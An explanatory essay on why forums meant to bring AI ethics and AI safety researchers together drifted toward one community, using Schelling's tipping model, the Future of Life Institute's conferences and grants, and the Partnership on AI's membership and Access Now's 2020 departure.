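# Why mixed ethics-and-safety forums drifted toward one research community

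## The two research communities and what it means for a forum to drift

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who study how artificial intelligence can do harm. The ethics community studies the harms of AI systems in their social setting, including questions of bias, accountability, labor and rights. The safety community studies alignment (getting a system to do what people intend), loss of control, misuse of powerful models, and catastrophic risk. The gravest catastrophic risk is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2015, conferences, membership bodies, expert groups and summits have tried to bring the two communities together. Many ended up serving mainly one of them, and which one differs from case to case.

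### What each community studies and where it came from

The two communities use different words. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Terms such as injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition and recourse (a person's means of contesting an automated decision) appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) and errors on unfamiliar kinds of input were characteristic of the safety papers. As remedies, ethics researchers wrote about designing systems with the people those systems affect, while safety researchers wrote about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally.

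The comparison probably makes the two vocabularies look closer than they are, because an alignment paper published at an ethics conference counts as ethics. For ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took everything published since 2018 at two yearly conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

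*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) says both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, as organizations began to adopt AI systems. Their roots are older and very different. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies. AI ethics gained momentum when deployed systems produced harms that researchers could document. AI safety goes back to mid-twentieth-century questions about how to control machines. Its modern form owes much to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who presented artificial general intelligence as an existential risk. It also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that asks how to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives people in the far future the same moral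 weight as people alive today.

Critics have long said that these ties made the safety community uniform and closed to outsiders. Bo and colleagues report that the field has since widened, partly in response to this criticism, to include technical work on AI governance and on the safety of whole systems, including their people and institutions. So the range of work called "safety" changed over the same years as the forums did.

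Bristow and colleagues find that a disagreement about probability underlies the difference in topics. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers tend to regard this risk as negligible, if not nonexistent, for the foreseeable future. Many of their other disagreements follow from this one, including those over how urgent each problem is, who should get the money, and whether people who talk about rogue AI are speaking in good faith. The communities would still differ if they agreed on the odds, because safety work leans utilitarian and counts everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics work gives priority to the people who already carry most of the burden.

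### Why people expected cooperation

Outsiders can mistake the two fields for one. Häggström (2024) recounts a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety. Aaronson admitted that until a few months earlier he had thought the two names were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the communities "despise each other".

The expectation rested on more than similar names. Bristow and colleagues point out that both communities worry about competitive pressure among developers and about unaccountable companies, and that both support many of the same policy proposals. Both also fear that design flaws will be harder to undo later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study how to explain what models do, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and, most strikingly, how to learn human values and build them into a system. These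 shared interests have not produced much joint writing. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found the two literatures sharply separated across more than 6,000 papers.

In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop excerpted, the linguist Emily Bender called talk of a "schism" ahistorical because it implies a single field that never existed. The history above supports Bender. But a forum can start out mixed even if the two communities never formed one field, and finding out whether it stayed mixed requires looking at that forum's own record.

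### People who fit neither label

Many researchers belong to neither community, or to both. In an extended abstract published at AIES in October 2024, Bristow and colleagues call the two "overlapping communities" and the choice between them a false binary. Their full paper lists groups that the binary leaves out, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and the accelerationists who want AI to advance faster. It also lists questions that cut across the camps, such as whether openly released models will pose a serious risk. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some people treat alignment as a third camp, while others place it under ethics or safety.

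Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts and asked for their primary research area instead of using the two labels. The sample included 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical (the study of AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 governance and 10 normative researchers. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was founded to include both communities, so their sample probably has a larger share of people between the two than the field does. Still, the 25 governance researchers show why it is hard to sort a list of attendees into two groups, since a lawyer who works on AI liability, for example, could go in either.

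### Drift and three things that resemble it

A mixed forum is a conference, membership body, expert group or summit that set out to include both communities. Drift is a lasting change in such a forum toward one of them, and an outsider can observe it in three places:

- who takes part, as speakers, authors, members or signatories
- what is on the agenda, in calls for papers, sessions and working groups
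- what the forum produces, whether papers, guidelines or declarations.

The three need not change together. An expert group can keep every member until it ends and still publish a document that only half of them recognize as theirs. The word "lasting" matters too, because one lopsided program may reflect only who was free that week. Drift has to be measured from the forum's actual mixture in its first years, because some founders announced a mixture that they never achieved.

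Growth in one community can look like drift. Suppose a conference begins with 50 people from each community and five years later has 50 from ethics and 150 from safety. The ethics share has halved even though nobody has left. If safety research grew threefold everywhere in those years, the conference kept pace with it. Headcounts, unlike shares, show whether the ethics group shrank or the safety group grew.

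In other forums, both communities lose influence to companies or governments. Ethics and safety researchers disappear from the main stage, and investment or national security replaces their subjects. Critics from either side may describe this as a victory for the other, since they mostly see their own side's losses.

The third look-alike is harder to spot. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways people deal with the tension between ethics and safety. In radical confrontation, one side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people decline to take up the other side's arguments. In compartmentalized coexistence, the two sides share venues but pursue separate agendas and acknowledge each other only rhetorically. In critical bridging, they map their disagreements openly and look for problems they can work on together.

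At a conference, coexistence means that the two communities attend separate tracks, or share panels where each states its priorities and nobody asks a difficult question. Sometimes they divide the work, with one group taking fairness and the other alignment. This is not drift, because attendance can stay balanced for years. It may make drift easier later, though, because a track that only one community attends can move to another conference without the other attendees noticing much.

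Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also tried to count the modes in their collection of papers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two fields' concerns. Low scores on both meant disengagement, and high scores on both meant bridging. High engagement with low integration meant confrontation, and low engagement with high integration meant coexistence. Disengagement accounted for 95.4 percent of the papers. Of the other 163 papers, the scores classed 72 as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48 against 0.34 percent), and safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to coexist with it (2.71 against 1.36 percent).

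Bridging is clearly rare, but the 95.4 percent figure and the other exact counts are less certain than they look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scale gives the lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field, and someone writing about a technical fault in a neural network may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination. The scoring was also hard to reproduce. When the two researchers rated 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was at first only moderate for engagement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and lower for integration (0.38). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they changed their own ratings wherever they found the model's reasoning persuasive.

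### Five explanations

Where a forum did drift, five explanations compete:

- Funder priorities: those who pay for travel, staff and research favor one community's questions, and participation follows the money.
- Corporate membership: companies that join a forum gain influence over its agenda and steer it toward the risks that cost them least.
- Civil-society exits: civil-society organizations (nonprofits independent of companies and governments) leave when they conclude that they have no influence, as the digital rights group Access Now did when it quit the Partnership on AI in 2020, and their subjects leave with them.
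- Venue prestige: researchers submit work where their own field gives them credit for it, so a venue known for one kind of paper attracts more of that kind.
- The politicization of existential risk after 2023: once the subject became a public fight, appearing at a forum began to look like taking a side.

Some of these explanations are also accusations that the communities make against each other, so they need care. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers complain that existential risk draws money and attention away from present harms, while some on the safety side dispute that this imbalance exists. Bristow and colleagues themselves hold that talk of existential risk serves technology companies by making their products sound powerful and turning regulators toward distant problems. If so, we would expect corporate members to push a forum toward safety. But companies can also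 prefer a mild version of ethics made of voluntary principles, so the corporate explanation alone does not predict which way a forum will drift. *Measuring the Machine* counts financial interests among the causes of the wider divide but calls it simplistic to treat them as the only one.

### Exit, voice and tipping

All five explanations depend on people deciding to stay or go. The economist Albert Hirschman described that decision in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who think an organization is getting worse can leave, which is exit, or they can stay and try to change it by complaining, voting or organizing, which is voice. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice time to work. Hirschman argued that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have been the most forceful critics. When the most demanding parents move their children to private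 schools, the public schools lose the people who would have pressed for improvement. A drifting forum may grow quieter for the same reason, so quiet is poor evidence that the remaining members are content.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* restates the idea as a game between members and leaders. Exit and voice both have drawbacks. Leaders can prevent exit by choosing a different policy, and voice gets members a share of what everyone gains when they stay. In a forum, the leaders are the organizers, who can often keep a community by giving it real control over part of the program.

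Hirschman's account is about why one member leaves. The economist Thomas Schelling asked what happens when each departure changes the setting for those who stay. His *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) is mainly about Black and white residents of American cities, but he wrote that one of its models would fit membership of a club or university just as well. In that model, everyone prefers the same place, but each person has a limit on how far the other group may outnumber their own. People leave when their limit is exceeded, the least tolerant first. They react to the current ratio without trying to predict how it will change.

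Schelling considered a case with 100 white and 50 Black residents. In each group, the median person accepts equal numbers and the most tolerant accepts being outnumbered two to one. Twenty-five of each could live together contentedly, but the mixture does not last. It attracts newcomers, eventually more from one group than from the other, and then the least tolerant members of the outnumbered group begin to leave. The only stable outcomes are all of one group or all of the other. With equal groups and much higher tolerance, a stable mixture of 80 and 80 becomes possible. The results also hold if everybody likes a mixed neighborhood and leaves only to avoid being in too small a minority.

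The same logic applies to a forum. In this invented example, a forum has 50 ethics members and 50 safety members. The ethics members always stay. Each safety member stays only while safety's share is at or above a personal minimum. That minimum is 50 percent for ten of them, 45 percent for another ten, and 40, 30 and 15 percent for ten each. At the start, everyone is satisfied. Then a grant ends, and three of the most tolerant safety members can no longer afford to come.

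| Who leaves | Safety members remaining | All members | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 50 | 100 | 50.0% |
| Three who lost their grant | 47 | 97 | 48.5% |
| Ten who need 50% | 37 | 87 | 42.5% |
| Ten who need 45% | 27 | 77 | 35.1% |
| Ten who need 40% | 17 | 67 | 25.4% |
| Ten who need 30% | 7 | 57 | 12.3% |
| The last seven, who need 15% | 0 | 50 | 0% |

The grant accounts for three departures and the changing mixture for the other 47. If nobody had required more than 40 percent, the same three departures would have led to no others, leaving 47 safety members. The outcome also depends on who leaves first. If the three had come from the ten who insist on half, the departures would have stopped with ten safety members left, at 16.7 percent. Growth can also start the process. If one ethics member joined the original hundred, 40 safety members would leave in turn.

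Housing data give some support to Schelling's idea. Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, studied American census tracts from 1970 to 2000 and found that white residents left in a tipping-like pattern in most cities, at minority shares between 5 and 20 percent. Skipping a conference is far easier than selling a house, which should make forums tip more easily than neighborhoods. But a researcher can attend several conferences a year, and organizers can invite back the people they are losing, both of which may make tipping less likely. Schelling deliberately left organized action out of his model.

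Schelling also warned that one can seldom infer motives from the final pattern. An all-ethics forum could result from hostility, from one expired grant, or from a mild dislike of being outnumbered. Telling these causes apart requires knowing who left first, what they said when they left, and what had changed just before.

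## The Future of Life Institute conferences and the funders behind them

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It is now best known for its 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models. It also ran conferences in 2015, 2017 and 2019, and a grant program that paid many of the speakers. Mostly the same donors supported both, so the conferences are a good place to look for a funder's influence on a forum.

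### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The first conference brought more than 75 people to San Juan. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, paid for it together with two organizations he had helped start, the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Nine of the eleven members of the scientific committee came from AI research or AI companies, including three founders of DeepMind. The other two were an economist and a physicist.

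According to the program in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the guests heard an opening overview and then spent three hours on each of four subjects: the economic effects of AI, how and when people might build human-level AI, whether an "intelligence explosion" could follow, and law and ethics. These sessions were split evenly between AI's effects on society and the prospect of machines as capable as people.

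The guests were less evenly split. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include James Moor, a pioneer of computer ethics, Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons, and David Vladeck, who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Most of the others were AI researchers, executives, investors, or staff of organizations concerned with the long-term future.

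Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist who had co-written a book on machine morality, also attended the 2015 meeting. In a panel discussion, the Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he recalled being one of the few guests from outside the AI community who had long worked on AI ethics, law and policy. He said many relevant fields were missing or "did not really have a voice at that meeting", including machine ethics, the study of major accidents, and research on how human operators work with complex machinery. Wallach was contrasting AI researchers with everyone else, not safety with ethics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also came from outside AI, and he had a prominent place on the program.

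The conference led to an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million to fund such research. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, later judged that the conference had persuaded many prominent people to take AI safety more seriously.

### Where the 2015 grant money went

The institute planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift on a first round of grants and to keep $4 million for the areas that turned out most promising. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) projected that roughly half would go to computer science, 20 percent to policy, 15 percent to law, ethics and economics combined, and 15 percent to education. The suggested topics included liability, privacy, autonomous weapons and unemployment, so people who studied present harms could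 apply. But the institute gave priority to work on keeping AI beneficial even if it far surpassed its abilities at the time. Research on a near-term problem could also get priority if it looked like a first step toward a long-term solution.

Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and added $1,186,000, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 winners and planned to give them about $7 million. It later put the round's total at $6.5 million. The amounts below come from the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, except the last row, which is the remainder of the planned $7 million.

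| Type of grant | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI strategy and policy | 1 | $1,500,000 | 21% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 6% |
| Research projects | 32 | about $5.05 million | 72% |

Conferences and education received less than half of their expected share. The policy share was almost exactly as planned, but all of the money for the joint Oxford and Cambridge center, led by Bostrom, went to people who worked on the distant future. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the money would make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on "the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence".

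The research projects were more varied. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, Michael Webb studied the economic effects of AI, and Roff studied human control of weapons. But most were technical. When grantees presented their work at a workshop in January 2017, 18 of the 26 talks were in sessions on value learning, verification, control and related technical problems. Five were in a session on governance and ethics, two were about education and one about prediction.

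Safety donors used one of the small grants to fund an early attempt to fix the problem Wallach had noticed. He received $180,000, about an eighth of what Bostrom's center got, for three years of workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The workshops brought AI researchers together with machine ethicists, engineers and policy specialists, and Wallach called the project "silo-busting". One of its main topics was whether work on short-term problems helps with long-term ones.

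### The AAAI workshop, February 2016

A year after Puerto Rico, many of the new grantees spoke at a one-day workshop in Phoenix, at the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) has two sessions on "AI and Ethics" in the morning and three on "AI & Safety" in the afternoon. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and his colleague Richard Mallah opened the afternoon with a talk about the grant program. At least 11 of the 13 researchers who spoke after them had grants from the program.

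The talks fit poorly with the coexistence described earlier, even though the day appeared to have a separate part for each community. Of the seven talks in the ethics sessions, three were about giving machines morals or designing ethical systems. The others covered a safer way for an AI system to pursue its goals, routes to dangerous AI, how to model progress in AI, and why a technological singularity might never come. No title mentioned bias, discrimination or workers, although the organizers had invited papers on AI's effect on work. In these sessions "ethics" mostly meant the ethics of machines, and researchers who studied the harms of deployed systems were largely absent from both halves of the day.

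### Asilomar, January 2017

The next conference, at Asilomar in California, was about twice as large and had a broader mix of guests. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 155 people. They included Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, both critics of the social effects of AI, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the investor Alexander Tamas and an MIT-based research center.

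The program's structure hardly changed. It opened with a session on economics and law, followed by one session each on the economy, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law, policy and ethics. Crawford was on a law panel with Google's general counsel and Sam Altman of OpenAI, while Romero and Goose discussed policy and governance. Crawford, Romero and Goose all spoke on Sunday morning, in the last session of the conference.

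The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 short statements about how people should develop AI. The institute's staff drafted a list from published reports and surveyed the guests before they arrived. Small groups then revised the wording at the meeting, and a final survey measured support for each version. The final list included only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

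The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) puts five principles under research, thirteen under ethics and values, and five under longer-term issues. By those headings, ethics leads long-term risk by thirteen to five. But two of the thirteen are about highly autonomous or highly advanced systems, and one of these, value alignment, is the central problem of AI safety. Another two, on safe systems and human control, could belong to either community. A count by subject gives a closer result:

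| Subject | Principles |
|---|---|
| Near-term ethics, such as privacy, transparency in court and shared prosperity | 9 |
| Advanced AI and long-term risk | 7 |
| Safety and human control of any system | 2 |
| Research funding, culture and policy links | 5 |

Other readers might classify a principle or two differently, but the list would still mix ethics and safety. Surprisingly, none of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination, which were already central to AI ethics. The closest is the principle that AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity.

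The 90 percent rule made the guest list very important. If all of the roughly 155 guests had answered the survey, 16 of them could have blocked a principle, while the handful of civil-society guests were too few to block or pass one. Broad support also hid some disagreement. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, accepted the one warning against assuming an upper limit on AI's abilities, but complained that it implied superhuman AI was close. He thought this distracted people from nearer problems, including job loss and terrorists' use of AI. One of the institute's own guests had therefore made a version of the "distraction" argument six years before it became a public dispute.

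### Was the 2019 meeting narrower?

In January 2019 the institute returned to Puerto Rico for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of things people can. Gronlund (2019) writes in *Beneficial AGI 2019* that many groups had formed to make present and near-future AI safe and beneficial, and that the institute now wanted "to look further ahead". A month before the meeting, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, who had helped organize the first two conferences, told a Carnegie Council audience that it would perhaps concentrate more on long-term concerns. She added that there were now whole conferences on fairness in AI.

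| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | more than 75 | about 155 | about 135 |
| Main sessions on law, work or ethics, out of four after the opening | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Guests from rights groups | none named | ACLU, Human Rights Watch | none named |

The program was narrower. Its main sessions covered the future people should aim for, technical safety, strategy and governance, and next steps. Panels discussed whether anyone should build superintelligence and whether AGI should be conscious. Employment came up in only one panel, on how people would find income and purpose if AGI made everyone unemployable. One debate was about whether near-term and long-term safety efforts help or hinder each other. The meeting ended with an electronic vote to rank action items.

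By 2019, the Future of Life Institute's guest list still included many researchers interested in ethics and reached further abroad, but it had lost the civil-society advocates and several of the legal scholars. *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) does not list Crawford, Whittaker, Romero, Goose, Calo, Roff or Asaro. Wallach came back. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, also attended, as did several people from DeepMind's ethics group and Adrian Weller, who led a group on fairness, transparency and privacy. At least eight guests worked at organizations in China, including three at Tencent.

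Guest lists don't show whether the missing people declined an invitation or never got one. The case for drift is also weaker than the table suggests, because one meeting with an announced theme does not establish a lasting change, and the series became more mixed in 2017 before it narrowed. Tallinn, Musk and Open Philanthropy already supported the institute's work before Asilomar, so their interest in long-term risk cannot by itself explain why the 2017 and 2019 meetings were so different. Gronlund's explanation, that the institute specialized as other organizations took up present harms, fits the timing better.

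### How money shapes a forum without excluding anyone

A funder can affect who comes to a meeting without turning anyone away. The institute's conferences were "invite-only", so attendance depended heavily on the organizers' own contacts. Anthony Aguirre, one of the organizers, told Gizmodo that they wanted very diverse participants but also wanted to ground the process in the knowledge of AI developers. That is a reasonable aim for a meeting about future technology, but it gives an engineer who is building a system a stronger claim to an invitation than a tenant who was refused a flat because of it.

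Grants then add people to the guest list. Under the 2015 call, winners could spend some of their money on travel and on organizing workshops, and the institute held its workshop for grantees immediately before the Asilomar conference. All 25 grantees who spoke at that workshop were also among the conference guests, making up about a sixth of the total. A grant program that mostly funds technical safety will bring mostly technical safety researchers to the next meeting, even if nobody keeps ethics researchers out.

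Ordinary grant conditions also give grantees a reason to speak at events like the one in Phoenix, and such talks add to the safety side of a shared program. The institute asked applicants to state what papers, software or events they would produce each year, and winners had to report their progress annually. Open Philanthropy planned to follow their publications and conference presentations.

Open Philanthropy attended the meeting where the panel chose the winners, and was pleased that the panel had not unduly favored either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. It did not mention the AI ethics community as a third group that needed fair treatment. It also disclosed personal ties to applicants. Five applicants had links to the Future of Humanity Institute, where an Open Philanthropy staff member was a research associate. The head of another applicant, the Machine Intelligence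 Research Institute, shared a house with two analysts from GiveWell, the charity evaluator closely linked to Open Philanthropy. None of this proves favoritism, but it suggests how a funder comes to know one community's proposals much better than another's.

The institute's next call for proposals, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, was narrower. It put technical research first, whereas the 2015 call had given law, economics and education their own expected shares. The change came before the AGI conference, as we would expect if grants influence later meetings, but also if both changes followed from one decision to specialize.

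### Two streams of money

By 2019 donors interested in very different problems were attending the Future of Life Institute's meetings, though their grants remained more separate. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, was a guest, and his biography in the institute's guest list names OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and three academic centers as recipients of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money. Tim Hwang, another guest, directed the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Knight Foundation and others announced a $27 million fund for that initiative in January 2017, within days of the institute's Asilomar conference. Hoffman spoke at Asilomar and attended again in 2019.

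Open Philanthropy became the largest funder on the safety side. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call, and that November it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended tens of millions of dollars in grants in recent years, mostly for work on AI.

The ethics and public-interest funders are mostly large general foundations. In November 2023 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. In October 2025 Humanity AI, a new ten-member coalition led by MacArthur and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years. Ford and Mozilla also joined the coalition.

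These figures complicate a common complaint among ethics researchers that existential risk gets the funding, but they are hard to compare. A call for technical research funds one kind of work, while the Humanity AI pledge covers democracy, education, culture, labor and security. Much of the pledge may go to community groups, artists or schools that would never submit a paper to an AI conference. Funding that reaches people who might attend matters more for a forum than the total.

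Funders paid for communities that already existed, which is a good reply to the charge that they divided the field. Bostrom's institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were working on superintelligence well before Musk's gift, and Wallach had spent years on machine ethics. Open Philanthropy thought some of the 2015 winners would probably have found money elsewhere. On this view, donors chose between two sets of researchers who already disagreed about which harms mattered most.

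That is probably right about where the division came from, but it is less convincing about what happened afterward. Donors can enlarge one side of a disagreement they did not start, and the 2015 donors openly wanted to change what researchers worked on. Open Philanthropy hoped to bring mainstream academics into a new field, and the institute told applicants that they did not need prior publications on the subject. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, said that his grant would "launch work" on how AI systems can act cautiously when they meet something their designers never anticipated.

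## The Partnership on AI and the departure of Access Now

Companies attended the Future of Life Institute's conferences, which donors paid for, but they help fund and govern the Partnership on AI. Five companies founded the Partnership in 2016, companies still supply about half of its income, and its bylaws give them half of the board seats. If corporate membership pushes a mixed forum toward one community, the effect should be visible at the Partnership. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from it in October 2020, which was the best-known civil-society exit from any mixed forum.

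### From five companies to more than 140 partners

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on September 28, 2016. Fortune (2016) mentioned the idea of a technological singularity and Elon Musk's worry that robot investors might start wars alongside the news. Yann LeCun, who directed Facebook's AI research, spoke instead of people's trust in researchers and of "consideration for human values". According to BetaNews' *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft create Partnership on AI*, each member would contribute money and research, and the board would have equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members.

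Apple joined in January 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that the board would also include people from six other organizations, among them OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the MacArthur Foundation.

The Partnership on AI became a mixed forum that May, when it admitted 22 organizations, including Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* called the Partnership an "industry-led attempt" to get ahead of AI's social and economic problems and said its plan had seven "thematic pillars". The Future of Humanity Institute chose the pillar on safety-critical AI. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose researchers come from both communities, joined the same month. Its director hoped to find "new allies", according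 to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence joins international coalition*.

In October the Partnership on AI added another 21 members. Amnesty International, the free-expression group Article 19 and the AI Now Institute joined at the same time as the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on alignment. The Partnership also named its first executive director, Terah Lyons, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House.

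The Partnership's early projects included a fellowship for people from civil society and a best-paper award, which it gave at the AIES conference in 2018. It also started working groups that year. The timeline in its *Progress Through Partnership* lists four: fairness, transparency and accountability; safety-critical AI; labor and the economy; and AI's effects on society. Each community therefore had its own group from the start, so they could easily coexist without having to work together.

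### Who pays and who decides

The founding companies gave multiyear grants. Every company that joins now makes a yearly contribution, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, which mentions no such payment for nonprofits. Companies cannot earmark their main contributions for specific projects. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) calculated from a projected revenue of $8.1 million that the 23 corporate members at the time each paid in the low to mid six figures.

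Philanthropy provided 47 percent of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and companies provided 53 percent, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). An earlier list of its donors includes Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, Ford, Knight and Sloan. In May 2026 it received $500,000 from Humanity AI, the foundation coalition described in the previous section (Partnership on AI, 2026). These are public-interest funders, and none of them paid for the safety conferences. If philanthropic funders had set the Partnership's direction, we would expect it to lean toward ethics.

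The Partnership on AI's income varies from year to year. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) lists revenue of $6.5 million in 2023, when the organization ran a deficit of about $1.5 million, and $9.0 million in 2024. It ended 2024 with net assets of $7.2 million, enough for about ten months of spending. It could survive losing one corporate member, but probably not several at once.

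The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. A roster in its *Our Team*, from before the latest changes, lists nine directors from companies and nine from elsewhere, including the ACLU, the Ford Foundation, the BBC and several universities. The split is equal only if OpenAI counts as a company, although it joined as a nonprofit. None of the 18 came from an organization devoted to AI safety. In 2026 the Partnership replaced its chair, an Apple research director, with the BBC's head of research and development.

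Directors approve the overall strategy and admit new partners, but the staff decide what a project concludes, working with the partners who take part. A partner can attend meetings, help write guidance and sit on a steering committee. It cannot order the staff to publish something or block a document on its own. It also cannot make another partner follow the Partnership's recommendations, which companies adopt voluntarily, even when they helped to write them.

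These rules make it hard for a company to buy a particular finding, but they do less to limit the influence a company gains by threatening to leave. The Partnership loses a six-figure contribution when a company leaves, but only the credibility of the group's name when a rights group does. In Hirschman's terms, this gives staff a financial reason to listen to unhappy companies before unhappy rights groups. No company is known to have used this advantage, though it might matter even if no one mentions it.

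### How the membership changed

The full count for October 2017 comes from that year's two announcements, with Google and its laboratory DeepMind counted as separate partners. The annual report for 2025 lists 141 names. The table groups rights, privacy, equality and labor organizations with research centers on technology and society.

| | October 2017 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 19 (36%) | 25 (18%) |
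| Ethics and rights groups | 18 (34%) | about 35 (25%) |
| Safety groups | 3 (6%) | 4 (3%) |
| Others, such as universities, foundations, news organizations and UN agencies | 13 (25%) | about 77 (55%) |
| All partners | 53 | 141 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The safety count excludes Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, because it does all kinds of AI research. It also excludes The Future Society, which works on AI governance. Including both would raise the count to six, still a very small share.

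Neither community displaced the other. The number of ethics and rights groups roughly doubled, but their share of the membership fell because the Partnership recruited so many organizations that belong to neither. Companies' share also fell by half, so any growth in their influence did not come from making up more of the membership.

### What Access Now hoped for and why it left

Access Now joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 and published a statement calling ethical principles only a first step that had to lead to enforcement and "new, binding safeguards". It hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding developers accountable, and it asked for a balance of business and civil-society representatives. One of its staff already sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, and it wanted to continue that work more broadly.

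Much of this was more than the Partnership had ever offered. Its purpose was to develop best practices, inform the public and host discussion. It could not bind anyone, so part of the later disappointment was predictable.

Access Now's resignation letter came out on October 13, 2020, four days after the Partnership's annual members' meeting ended. Access Now wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership, but gave no examples. VentureBeat reported that the Partnership then had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights organizations, which seems to contradict the letter. But "nonprofit" is a much wider category than civil society, so rights groups could be heavily outnumbered even with a nonprofit majority. In October 2017, 34 of the 53 partners were nonprofit or academic, and only about nine of those were rights,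 civil-liberties or privacy groups. The rest included engineering departments, professional societies and OpenAI.

Access Now also wrote that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. This is the most serious complaint, since influence over companies was the reason to join. But a year is a short time to judge such influence, and an ordinary member sees only part of what the staff and the companies discuss.

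In its letter, Access Now said the Partnership's publications were of no use to it because of a lack of consensus and "radically differing views." It objected that documents acceptable to everyone contained nothing a campaigner could use, but it did not accuse the companies of dictating them.

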